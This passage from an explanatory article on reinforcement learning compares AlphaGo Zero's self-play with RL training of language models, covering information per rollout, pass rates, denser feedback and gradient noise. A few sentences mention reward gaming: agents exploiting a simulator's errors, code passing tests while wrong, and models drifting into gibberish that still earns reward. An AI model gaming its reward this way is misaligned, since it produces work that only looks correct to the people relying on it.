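where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$. The next time a similar position comes up, the network favours B before any search, so the search can spend its simulations on what happens after B. That produces a still better policy for the network to learn. The real results keep this process honest. Without them, the search would build on the network's own misjudgments, and nothing would correct them.

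The second part of the loss is the one used in pretraining, with the search's probabilities in place of the token that a human wrote. The network still imitates a player, but one that is stronger than it is and improves as it does. The search also gives the network much more to learn from than the result of a game, which carries at most one bit of information, because it provides a target for all 362 possible moves (including passing) in every position. In the three-day run, the training program sampled about 1.4 billion positions from 4.9 million games, or roughly 290 per game. These targets overlap a good deal, and each one took 1,600 simulations to produce, so the extra information required a lot of computation. By contrast, a language model trained with GRPO usually gets one score for a whole rollout.

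Even after 40 days of training, the network still needed search to play at a superhuman level. Without search, its rating fell by more than 2,000 points, to well below that of the program that beat Lee Sedol.

### Was reward necessary?

Chess programs passed human players without reinforcement learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using a hand-written evaluation formula and a very fast search. Programs of this type kept improving for two decades. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes them as limited by the combined chess mastery of the people who designed the formula. If so, the limit was far above human play, because search can turn mediocre judgments of individual positions into very strong moves.

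RL still did better at the time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to several games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

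Stockfish has since adopted a neural network. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had a rating of 3652 in April 2026, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. Go is better evidence than chess that reward is necessary, because before AlphaGo, Go programs that combined search with hand-written knowledge had reached only a strong amateur level.

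Video games show that RL can also work without using known rules to search ahead. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, or more than 40 years at normal speed, though a 2022 successor cut this by a factor of 200. The human benchmark comes from a games tester with limited practice, so passing it doesn't mean beating the best players.

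### Why games suited RL, and how language differs

AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so it could simulate many lines of play exactly before each move. A language model working on a formal proof or a computer program has something similar, because a proof checker or a test machine can run each attempt and undo it. But no program can predict exactly how a customer will answer an email or how a new product will affect a market. An agent that learns from a poor simulation may become good at exploiting the simulation's errors.

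The reward was exact too, since a scoring rule determines who has won. A program can check the answer to a maths problem almost as reliably. Software tests are less reliable, because code can pass them and still be wrong. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging a research plan or a legal strategy.

Self-play also kept the difficulty matched to the player's skill. A player facing an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its games, and a pass-or-fail result carries the most information when the pass rate is one half. This is true even at the start, when both copies move at random, and it stays true as they improve together. A fixed maths problem doesn't get harder as the model gets better, so developers have to keep finding problems that it solves only some of the time. A model can write new problems for itself, but something still has to check the answers.

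Finally, a Go program needs to know about fewer things than a language agent. The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19, which contains everything relevant to the game. A language agent may need to know about tax law, a company's old code and what its user meant by an ambiguous request. RL would be a very slow way to learn all this, which is one reason developers start from a pretrained model. AlphaZero's training also produced a separate network for each game, which fits Ord's expectation that RL brings narrower gains than pretraining.

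These differences make it hard to copy AlphaGo Zero's training loop. DeepSeek-AI tried a similar tree search while developing R1 and gave it up. The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in chess, and the developers struggled to train a value network that could reliably judge a half-finished answer. Even an exact simulator and reward do not guarantee success. Chess has both, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. This may be partly because developers have put little effort into chess.

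### Chess without search

A network can also reach a very high level by imitation, if what it imitates is already superhuman. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, taking 50 milliseconds for each. A network with 270 million parameters learned by supervised learning to predict these 15.3 billion estimates, rather than the humans' moves. It played the move with the highest predicted value without looking ahead, although the researchers let Stockfish help it finish games that it had practically won.

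The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Humans resign lost positions where programs keep playing, programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites the gap as a reason to avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. Stockfish, which supplied the network's training labels, was rated 2713 against programs when given 50 milliseconds per move, about 400 points higher than the network. Ruoss and colleagues think the method is unlikely to do much better than the source of its labels.

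A smaller network trained to predict the value of every legal move solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, compared with 65.7% for one trained to predict only Stockfish's chosen move. Most of the advantage seems to come from having about 30 times as many labels, since it largely disappeared when the researchers equalised the amount of data.

Supervised learning can therefore pass on superhuman skill, but something else has to produce that skill first. Here it came from Stockfish's search and evaluation network. Ruoss and colleagues trace that network's training back to an older Stockfish that used human chess heuristics rather than RL. Stockfish's developers have also trained on data from Leela's self-play, so this route past human play is not entirely free of RL. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the strongest network that plays without search, Leela's Chessformer, learned by supervised imitation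 of AlphaZero-style self-play.

### Does starting from humans hold a system back?

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo because it never imitated humans. They suggest that language models may be stuck in a "local minimum", a way of solving problems that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists. They attribute this to human text, which mostly records results and leaves out the reasoning. A model that sees many completed sums can lower its loss by learning which symbols tend to follow which, without learning to add. When RL begins, the model tries only solutions close to those habits.

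They tested the idea on a 9-by-9 Go board. One program learned by RL from scratch, while others began by imitating games by the top 100 players. The program trained from scratch won every game against one trained only by imitation. Against programs trained by imitation and then RL, with a penalty for drifting from the imitative policy, it won 66% of games when the penalty's weight was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5.

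These results reflect the penalty more than the starting point. The human start did the most harm where training held the program closest to it, and Han and colleagues accept that without a penalty and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same best policy. They argue that language models need the penalty because, without it, the models drift into gibberish that still earns reward. That is a danger when a learned model supplies the reward. But developers have made the penalty tiny or dropped it when a program can check the answers, as in the training of R1-Zero. That model's output began to mix languages and became hard to read, but its exam results improved greatly.

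AlphaGo Master also counts against the argument. It was first trained on human games and still beat the best professionals 60–0. Its loss to AlphaGo Zero may mean that starting from human games made it somewhat weaker, but that start clearly didn't keep it near human level.

Han and colleagues' experiment on a language model can't settle the matter, because the model had already been pretrained. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions about which vectors are perpendicular. RL alone raised its accuracy on 100 test questions from 89% to 93%, a difference of four questions that could easily be chance. When they first fine-tuned the model for 100 passes over 100 examples, its test accuracy after RL was only 80%. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer without working through the problem, and RL did not reverse this. This is reasonable evidence that narrow training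 on answers without reasoning can make later RL less effective. But the best result came from pretraining followed by RL, which is the standard method.

They consider it infeasible to start RL on language from random parameters. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about $10^{46}$ sequences of just ten tokens, and almost none of them would earn a reward. They suggest instead using RL first on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, then transferring the reasoning skills to language. They offer some indirect support, such as the benefits of training on code before ordinary text, but they did not test the transfer. They also acknowledge that badly chosen artificial tasks could limit a model just as human text might.

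## How much a model can learn per unit of compute

A pretrained model avoids the hopeless start that Han and colleagues describe, because some of its attempts at a task succeed. But with a pass-or-fail reward, each attempt yields very little information. In 2025 Toby Ord and Dwarkesh Patel each estimated how little, and their estimates are the main reason to doubt that RL could teach a model much about the world.

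### One bit at the end of a long rollout

In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, Ord first considers how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model could learn that much from a token only if it knew nothing about language. Once it knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. A well-trained model also uses the preceding text, and Ord estimates that the next token then carries about 3 bits for most of pretraining, including the end.

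He checks this against GPT-4, which he assumes has about $10^{12}$ parameters, enough to store about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of text. That is 3 bits of storage per token. The check is loose, because a network needn't fill its storage, and a model of the same size trained on ten times as much text would have room for only 0.3 bits per token.

In RL, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for a whole rollout. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, and the version that followed in May 2025 used about 23,000, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length. The ratio between the two kinds of training is then

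$$\frac{3 \text{ bits per token}}{1 \text{ bit per } 10{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = 30{,}000.$$

Ord's other case is an agent that works on a task for a long time. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. He guesses that a million tokens of output would have been enough. For a rollout of that length, the ratio is 3 million.

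Ord says in his headline that the new kind of training cuts the information available per hour by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, which is lower than his worked cases at both ends. He doesn't derive the range, but it is easy to reconstruct. At the upper end, he rounds 3 million to "on the order of" a million. The lower end fits the shorter rollouts that models train on before they move to long ones, since a rollout of about 330 tokens, at 3 bits per token, gives a ratio of 1,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, also gives a factor of about 1,000, for rollouts of thousands of tokens. The ratio grows in proportion to the length of the rollout, so it gets worse as developers train agents on longer tasks. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman as saying that a model training on month-long projects would learn one bit per month.

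These ratios count every token equally, but a token takes more hardware time in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, the hardware can process all the tokens of a text at once. In RL, the model generates them one after another, and the chips are idle for much of that time while data is loaded from memory. The gap is therefore wider in hardware hours than the ratios suggest.

### The pass rate

Ord's figure of one bit per rollout is a maximum, which a model reaches only when it succeeds half the time. Patel works out what happens at other pass rates. He splits the problem into two factors:

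$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}},$$

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Long rollouts reduce the number of samples per FLOP. Low pass rates reduce the number of bits per sample.

To keep things simple, he supposes that the answer is a single token, to which the model gives probability $p$. In supervised learning the model sees the correct answer, which conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. In RL it learns only whether its own guess was right. The information in that result is on average the binary entropy of $p$:

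$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Pass rate $p$ | Bits from the correct answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 | about 870 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | about 80 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | about 7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Patel's example is an untrained model completing "The sky is". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, seeing "blue" would give the model 16.6 bits of information. Finding out that its guess of "halcyon" was wrong would give it almost none, and it would have to guess about 100,000 times.

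Patel plots bits against the pass rate $p$ on a logarithmic scale. He considers the ordinary chart misleading because it shows RL doing reasonably well over most of the range from 0 to 100%. He assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On that assumption, a model that starts near zero spends most of its training at pass rates where RL yields almost no information, and RL becomes competitive only in a short stretch at the end.

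Readers objected to this choice of scale. The scaling laws that Patel appeals to describe how the loss falls with compute, and some commenters argued that if anything falls by a constant factor for each multiple of compute, it is the error rate. On that view, getting from 90% to 99% could take as much compute as getting from 0% to 90%, yet a chart of $\log p$ gives the second step very little space. The right scale depends on the task. Patel's suits a problem that the model almost never solves, but not an agent that already works nine times out of ten and needs to become dependable, although pass-or-fail results carry little information at high pass rates too (0.08 bits at 99%, the same as at 1%).

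Patel also had to correct the post. He originally claimed that RL had a further disadvantage, because a model has to find the right answer before it can learn anything important, and an untrained model would need around 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of finding it. Lukas Berglund pointed out that this counted the same problem twice, because the entropy formula already accounts for most guesses being wrong. Patel replaced the passage with a separate point, that updates at low pass rates are very noisy.

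Patel's formulas also mistakenly compare the information in one particular outcome with an average over outcomes. As a result, they make RL more informative than supervised learning whenever $p$ is above 50%. That can't be right, since anyone who sees the correct answer also knows whether their guess matched it. One commenter worked out a fair comparison for a model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the answer conveys 1.49 bits on average, and finding out whether a guess was right conveys 0.91. The figures in the table are exact if the model spreads its probability evenly over $1/p$ answers, so the argument about low pass rates still holds.

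Patel's factor raises Ord's ratio from 30,000 to about 370,000 when the pass rate is 1%, because a 10,000-token rollout then yields 0.08 bits instead of 1. Multiplying 30,000 by the 80 in the table would be wrong, because Ord's 3 bits per token already account for supervised learning. Besides choosing problems of suitable difficulty, developers can raise the pass rate by letting the model reason for longer or by adding mid-training, which is next-token training on selected data that resembles the tasks RL will use. According to Patel, ordering the material by difficulty does little for pretraining but is often essential for RL.

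### What the ceilings leave out

Ord says that his figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit for one method doesn't guarantee that a model learns more from it. Pretraining probably falls far short of its limit, because much of the surprise that the 3 bits measure can never be removed, such as the uncertainty over whether the falling glass "shattered" or "bounced".

Some bits are also more useful than others. Ord contrasts the result of a task, which nearly always matters to that task, with the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) illustrates this with a small theorem. If someone trains eight versions of a model and uses a test to pick one, the choice can convey at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits about the test. This doesn't limit how much better the chosen version can be, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate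 and a poor one.

A commenter in the discussion of Steven Byrnes's 2026 article on imitative learning applied the same idea to what a model knows. Pretraining has to store a huge number of separate facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. A general method of learning can be very short by comparison, and the commenter reckoned he could write a complete RL training program in 500 lines of Python. If RL mostly adjusts a model's general habits of reasoning, a small number of bits could change its behaviour a great deal, but that few bits can't fill in a detailed picture of some part of the world.

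Finally, a reward can carry more than one bit. Ord says that giving partial credit as a 32-bit number would raise the ceiling to 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares several kinds of feedback on open-ended tasks. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits and a 16-bit number at most 16, while 1,024 tokens of written advice could in principle carry about 17,600 if every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 were equally likely at every position. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the advice would carry about 3,000 bits, still far more than a score.

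Patel thinks people learn from experience mainly in this richer way. Someone who has run a start-up learns a great deal from seeing how customers, employees and investors behave, and very little from the single bit of whether the company succeeded. A language agent also receives observations, such as error messages, files and web pages, but ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens and doesn't train it to predict those observations.

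Ord accepts that all this could make his argument much weaker than it first seems, but he still thinks a millionfold gap is too large to ignore. If pretraining taught as little per token as RL does on million-token tasks, a model like GPT-4 would end up with less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters, which he finds hard to believe.

### The size of what RL adds

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. As Thinking Machines points out, the rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, which would fit in a file of about 0.67 megabytes. Someone with that file, the original model, the maths problems and the random numbers used in sampling could in principle recreate the trained model by rerunning the training and looking up each reward instead of checking the answer.

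A commenter on LessWrong estimated a similar size by a different method. He guessed that DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero's base model, could not be compressed much below 10 gigabytes, whereas about a megabyte of transcripts could capture what RL added. He assumed that pretraining and RL used roughly the same amount of compute, and concluded that RL was about 10,000 times less efficient.

The assumption of equal compute looks wrong. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, its RL stage covered about 53 billion, or 280 times fewer. Using the commenter's sizes of 10 gigabytes for pretraining and a megabyte for RL, pretraining then added only about 36 times as much per token as RL did, compared with Ord's 30,000. The ratio is smaller because 10 gigabytes is only about 0.005 bits per token of pretraining text, several hundred times below the 3-bit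 ceiling, while a megabyte is the most that RL's rewards could carry. Both sizes are guesses, and another participant doubted that transcripts were the right way to measure what RL had added. But the calculation shows how much the ratio depends on comparing ceilings.

Experiments that train very few parameters support the idea that RL adds little information. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of extra parameters. Thinking Machines used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. That provides at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. The smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million trainable parameters, did as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, small versions fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

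*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after RL that changed only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The whole update takes up 26 bytes, and supervised fine-tuning did not work well at that size. An update that small can't contain much mathematics, so it must have changed how the model used what it had already learned. The choice of model matters because the Qwen developers included pretraining data that improves their models' maths, which makes it hard to tell what RL contributes. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its main RL experiments for this reason.

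Byrnes used invented numbers to compare what pretraining and RL contribute. Suppose a program that typed at random would solve some problem with a probability of $10^{-100}$, pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining accounts for about 322 bits and RL for about 10, although RL is what made the model useful. He also inferred that if RL took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information and a similar share of the changes to the weights. A commenter replied that a small share of the information doesn't imply a small share of the weight changes. A rewarded rollout adjusts the parameters through every token, much as a page of pretraining text does, so RL could change them substantially while supplying only a few bits.

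### Few bits, aimed at the task

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had at first accepted Ord's reasoning, offered an explanation in July 2026 of why RL works so well if it is so inefficient. In his view, pretraining supplies many bits, but they are about predicting every token, and hardly anyone cares about most of those predictions. The single bit from an RL reward is about exactly what the developers want. If they want a model to get better at fixing software, for example, nearly everything in the pretraining signal is noise.

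He also offers a more speculative explanation of why progress can be so fast. Late in pretraining, the useful signal in each update is so weak compared with the noise that the parameters fluctuate without settling into finer improvements. When developers make the updates smaller at the end of pretraining, the loss drops suddenly because the noise no longer hides the signal. RL has a similar effect, but it concentrates all the improvement on one kind of task instead of spreading it over thousands.

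Millidge doesn't dispute the bit counts, and thinks they explain why RL works only on models that are already strong, because those models need only a small change. A program that starts an Atari game from scratch has to learn everything from its rewards, including how to interpret the screen, so it needs much more play than a person does.

His case rests largely on two observations, the first of which is how quickly RL works. He says that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in hundreds or thousands of steps, and that strong gains often appear within ten. Ten steps of R1-Zero's training would have supplied at most 5,120 bits, so if gains do come that quickly, those bits must be highly relevant to the task. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps in all, and early gains may be the easy ones, such as learning to put the answer in the expected format. Fast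 improvement also doesn't require a sparse reward. In an experiment described below, a model made large gains in about 150 steps with feedback on every token. A strong starting model may explain the speed as well as the choice of objective does.

His other observation is that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts does worse than RL. Fine-tuning computes a loss on every token, so he argues that it should easily beat RL if more bits meant more learning. However, the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which rollouts passed, and RL receives that same one bit per rollout. For a single update on fresh rollouts, fine-tuning on the successes even moves the parameters in the same average direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If fine-tuning does worse in practice, there must be another reason, perhaps that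 it ignores the failures or reuses old rollouts. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that dense signals are mostly noise.

### A direct test of denser feedback

A better test holds the task fixed and changes the amount of feedback. In the method that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes, a small student model writes its own rollouts, as in RL, but a stronger teacher model grades each token. The advantage of token $t$ is

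$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

which is negative when the student was more likely to write the token than the teacher would have been. In one example the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and forgets that they melt. The teacher's grades penalise the words that begin the mistaken approach. They don't penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then.

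The Qwen3 Technical Report compares this method with RL. The student model started at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). Distillation with token-by-token grades raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines later ran its own version on a student that started at 60%, and it reached 70% in about 150 steps.

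The denser signal clearly helped, which counts against the view that everything beyond the final result is noise. But it reduced compute only by a factor of ten, even though the teacher supplied thousands of grades for each one that RL supplied, if the rollouts were about 10,000 tokens long. Thinking Machines also estimated that taking the student from 60% to 70% by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's text would require about 2 million examples. On reasonable assumptions, that would use about as much compute as Qwen's RL. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 400,000 examples. Even so, a method with feedback on every token seems to have had no great advantage over one with a single bit per rollout. Counting bits correctly predicts that denser feedback saves compute, but it greatly overstates the saving, at least for a model that is already good at the task.

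These methods need a teacher that can already do the work, just as the chess network that played without search needed Stockfish. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that sparse rewards are most useful for models that can explore and find better behaviour, and dense grades from a teacher are better for compressing this behaviour into a smaller model.

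### Why companies pay for it

Another objection came from a commenter on Byrnes's article, who asked why companies would give RL 20% or more of their training compute if it were tens of thousands of times less efficient. A company should shift compute from one kind of training to another until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. The 20% is a guess based on public models, and Byrnes had no reliable source for it, but nobody in the discussion thought the true share was negligible.

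Byrnes narrowed his claim in response. He had written that an hour of RL should contribute orders of magnitude less to a model's *capabilities* than an hour of imitation. He changed this to say that it conveys orders of magnitude less *information*. He said RL makes a small change that greatly improves what companies care about, and that they get the same change by imitation whenever a stronger model is available to copy. Copying can't advance the state of the art, he argued, so companies use RL for their best models even though it takes more compute.

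This is a good answer, but it implies a large concession, that a bit from RL is worth far more to a company than a bit from pretraining, which is essentially Millidge's position. One participant suggested that perhaps one pretraining bit in a thousand concerns anything the company wants, which would shrink a ratio from 30,000 to 30. Another pointed to diminishing returns. By his figures, ten times as much pretraining compute removes only about 11% of the loss that training can still remove, so at today's scale even an inefficient alternative can be worth using. Writing a program that checks solutions also takes people far less work than writing the solutions. None of this shows how much RL has contributed in total, because a sensible budget equalises the benefit of the last hour of each kind of training, not their total benefits.

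Ord's best guess is that RL's shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities rather than their depth. Training DeepMind's Atari program on one game usually got in the way of another, although DeepMind had hoped it would use what it learned from one game in the next. Similarly, an agent that was superhuman at Go couldn't have played noughts and crosses. In pretraining, models learned about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically aimed at, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and each new GPT model had abilities that surprised its developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL, because its successes in mathematics and programming came in areas that companies had chosen to train on.

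Millidge agrees that RL's gains are narrow, but doubts that pretraining generalises any further. He thinks it only appears to, because predicting text involves practising an enormous variety of tasks. If he is right, developers could make RL broader by rewarding many more kinds of task. Pretraining text already contains this variety, but for RL, developers would have to build each task and pay for the rollouts.

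## Why RL updates are noisy, and what reduces the noise

The number of rollouts needed for training depends on noise as well as information. Information is how much a perfect learner could learn from a rollout's result. Noise is how much the parameter update varies from one batch of rollouts to the next, depending on which attempts the model happened to make. A pass-or-fail result at a 50% pass rate carries one bit whether the rollout has ten tokens or ten thousand, but the update from the longer rollout is much noisier. A better training method can reduce noise without extra rollouts, but no method can get more information from a result than it contains.

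### The simplest case

Suppose a task comes down to one choice, which the model gets right with probability $p$. The reward is 1 or 0, and the training program doesn't subtract an average reward as GRPO does. A correct attempt moves the parameters by one unit in the direction that makes the right choice more likely. A wrong attempt earns nothing, so it doesn't move them at all. The update from one rollout therefore has a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the ratio of signal to noise is

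$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Averaging over $N$ independent rollouts leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. The signal (the mean) then equals the noise (the standard deviation) when $N=(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. That is 99 rollouts at a pass rate of 1% and one at 50%. In supervised learning, every example of this task would show the right choice and produce the same parameter update, so there would be no noise.

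The model can still learn from batches smaller than this. With ten rollouts at a pass rate of 1%, about nine updates in ten do nothing, and the other one in ten changes the model a lot. The average over many updates is still correct, provided that each step is small enough that no single batch does much damage.

With GRPO, a low pass rate $p$ also makes it more likely that all 16 rollouts in a group fail, which leaves nothing to learn from. The probability of this is $(1-p)^{16}$.

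| Pass rate | Rollouts needed for signal to equal noise | Chance that all 16 rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 98% |
| 1% | 99 | 85% |
| 10% | 9 | 19% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.002% |

When a group contains one success and 15 failures, GRPO gives the success an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. Training on hard problems therefore involves many groups that produce no update and a few that produce large ones. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) shows that the average size of a GRPO update on one problem is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, times the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers. The first factor is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.1 at 1%. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, that factor would be $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1%, instead of five times.

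### One score for thousands of tokens

Most rollouts contain many choices, but GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at adding up the primes below 20 reached the right answer. Suppose both happened to begin with "Let's" and most of the others began with "First". The update would make "Let's" more likely, though the opening word had nothing to do with the result. Another batch might favour "First". These accidents cancel out on average, but they add noise to every update. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions contributed to the reward.

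To see how the noise grows, suppose that a rollout has $T$ tokens and only one of them matters. Each of the others also pushes the parameters by one unit whenever the rollout passes, but in a random direction. An irrelevant token contributes zero on average and has a variance of $p$. Adding $T-1$ of these to the variance of the token that matters gives

$$N=\frac{p(1-p)+(T-1)p}{p^2}=\frac{T-p}{p}$$

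rollouts for signal to equal noise. At a pass rate of 50%, a single-token task needs one rollout and a 10,000-token task needs about 20,000. Millidge's reply that the one bit in a reward is precisely about the task doesn't remove this problem, because the bit describes the whole rollout.

The calculation overstates the noise relative to the signal, since more than one token usually matters and a model is nearly certain of many tokens, which then hardly move the parameters. But the growth with length doesn't depend on these details. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a rollout receives a single reward between 0 and 1, the ratio of noise to signal has an upper bound that grows in proportion to the number of actions, provided the signal doesn't shrink as tasks get longer. If training comes close to that bound, doubling the length of a task doubles both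 the number of rollouts needed and the compute each one takes, so the total compute quadruples. This adds to the shortage of information that Ord described.

### What researchers have measured

OpenAI researchers measured noise across many kinds of training in 2018. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined the gradient noise scale as

$$\mathcal{B}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2},$$

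where $G$ is the true average gradient and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the gradient from one example, added up over all parameters. It is the batch size at which signal equals noise, so for the single choice above it is $(1-p)/p$. In their theory, an update from a batch of this size makes half as much progress as a perfectly clean one. Well below it, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed, and the total amount of data stays about the same. Well above it, extra data is mostly wasted.

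Averaged over training, the noise scale was about 150,000 tokens for a small language model, 1,000 to 20,000 frames for various Atari games, and 24 million frames for the five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2. Frames and tokens can only be compared loosely, but these figures don't suggest that RL is always noisier than prediction. Dota combines long games with widely varied situations, and its noise scale was over a thousand times that of Atari. The language model's noise scale rose steeply from about 1,000 tokens at the start of training, because the true gradient shrinks once a model has learned the easy things. This fits Millidge's account of late pretraining.

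Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated the effect of credit assignment. Their program had to label handwritten digits and received a reward for each correct label. The digits were independent of one another, so only the latest answer deserved the credit. But the researchers deliberately made the algorithm spread credit over earlier answers as well, with a horizon $h$ that they varied from 1 to 256. They derived that the variance of the update should be approximately

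$$\Sigma_\theta+\Pi_\theta\left(h+\frac{1}{h}-2\right),$$

where $\Sigma_\theta$ is the noise inherent in the task and $\Pi_\theta$ is the noise from misplaced credit, which disappears at $h=1$. The number of digits needed to reach 99% accuracy did rise roughly in a straight line with the horizon, though the fit was worse at short horizons and for larger networks. Real long tasks are harder than this, because an agent must also find a successful sequence of actions in the first place.

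Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale directly in two simulated control tasks. When they lengthened the rollouts 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale grew 41-fold for balancing a pendulum (from 13 to 533 rollouts) and 28-fold for a running robot (from 144 to 4,032). This growth is close to proportional, but the policies were small networks trained from scratch, and they didn't repeat the measurement on language models.

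The best evidence for language models comes from *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026). The study used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with eight rollouts per problem and between 64 and 4,096 problems per update. If an update is almost entirely noise, quadrupling the batch should halve the size of the gradient, because random errors partly cancel. The gradient shrank at nearly this rate up to 1,024 problems, so even an update based on 8,192 rollouts was mostly noise. Beyond that, the decline slowed, and doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 problems reduced the gradient by 18%, compared with the 29% expected from pure noise.

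Putting those two figures into McCandlish and colleagues' formula gives a noise scale of about 30,000 rollouts. This estimate is rough because the figures are medians from separate runs with different learning rates. By comparison, DeepSeek-AI used 512 rollouts per update for R1-Zero. Li and colleagues had removed problems that the model always or never solved, and favoured those it solved about half the time, so low pass rates can't explain most of the noise. Credit assignment is therefore the most likely cause.

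But the noise didn't waste many rollouts. After the researchers adjusted the learning rate for each batch size, runs with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 problems per update all needed about 123,000 rollouts to reach roughly 77% on recent AIME exams. That took 120 updates with the smallest of these batches and 15 with the largest. Batches of 2,048 or more needed 60% more rollouts. As the 2018 theory predicts, many noisy updates can teach a model as much as a few clean ones. So RL could still teach a model a lot even though each update is mostly noise.

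Small batches make training more fragile. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that at a batch size of 64, every method it tested collapsed immediately with a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate gradually during training prevented this. Thinking Machines had found that training with large batches was stable at a constant rate, which suggests that noise caused the collapse, though the experiments differed in other ways.

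### Assigning credit more precisely

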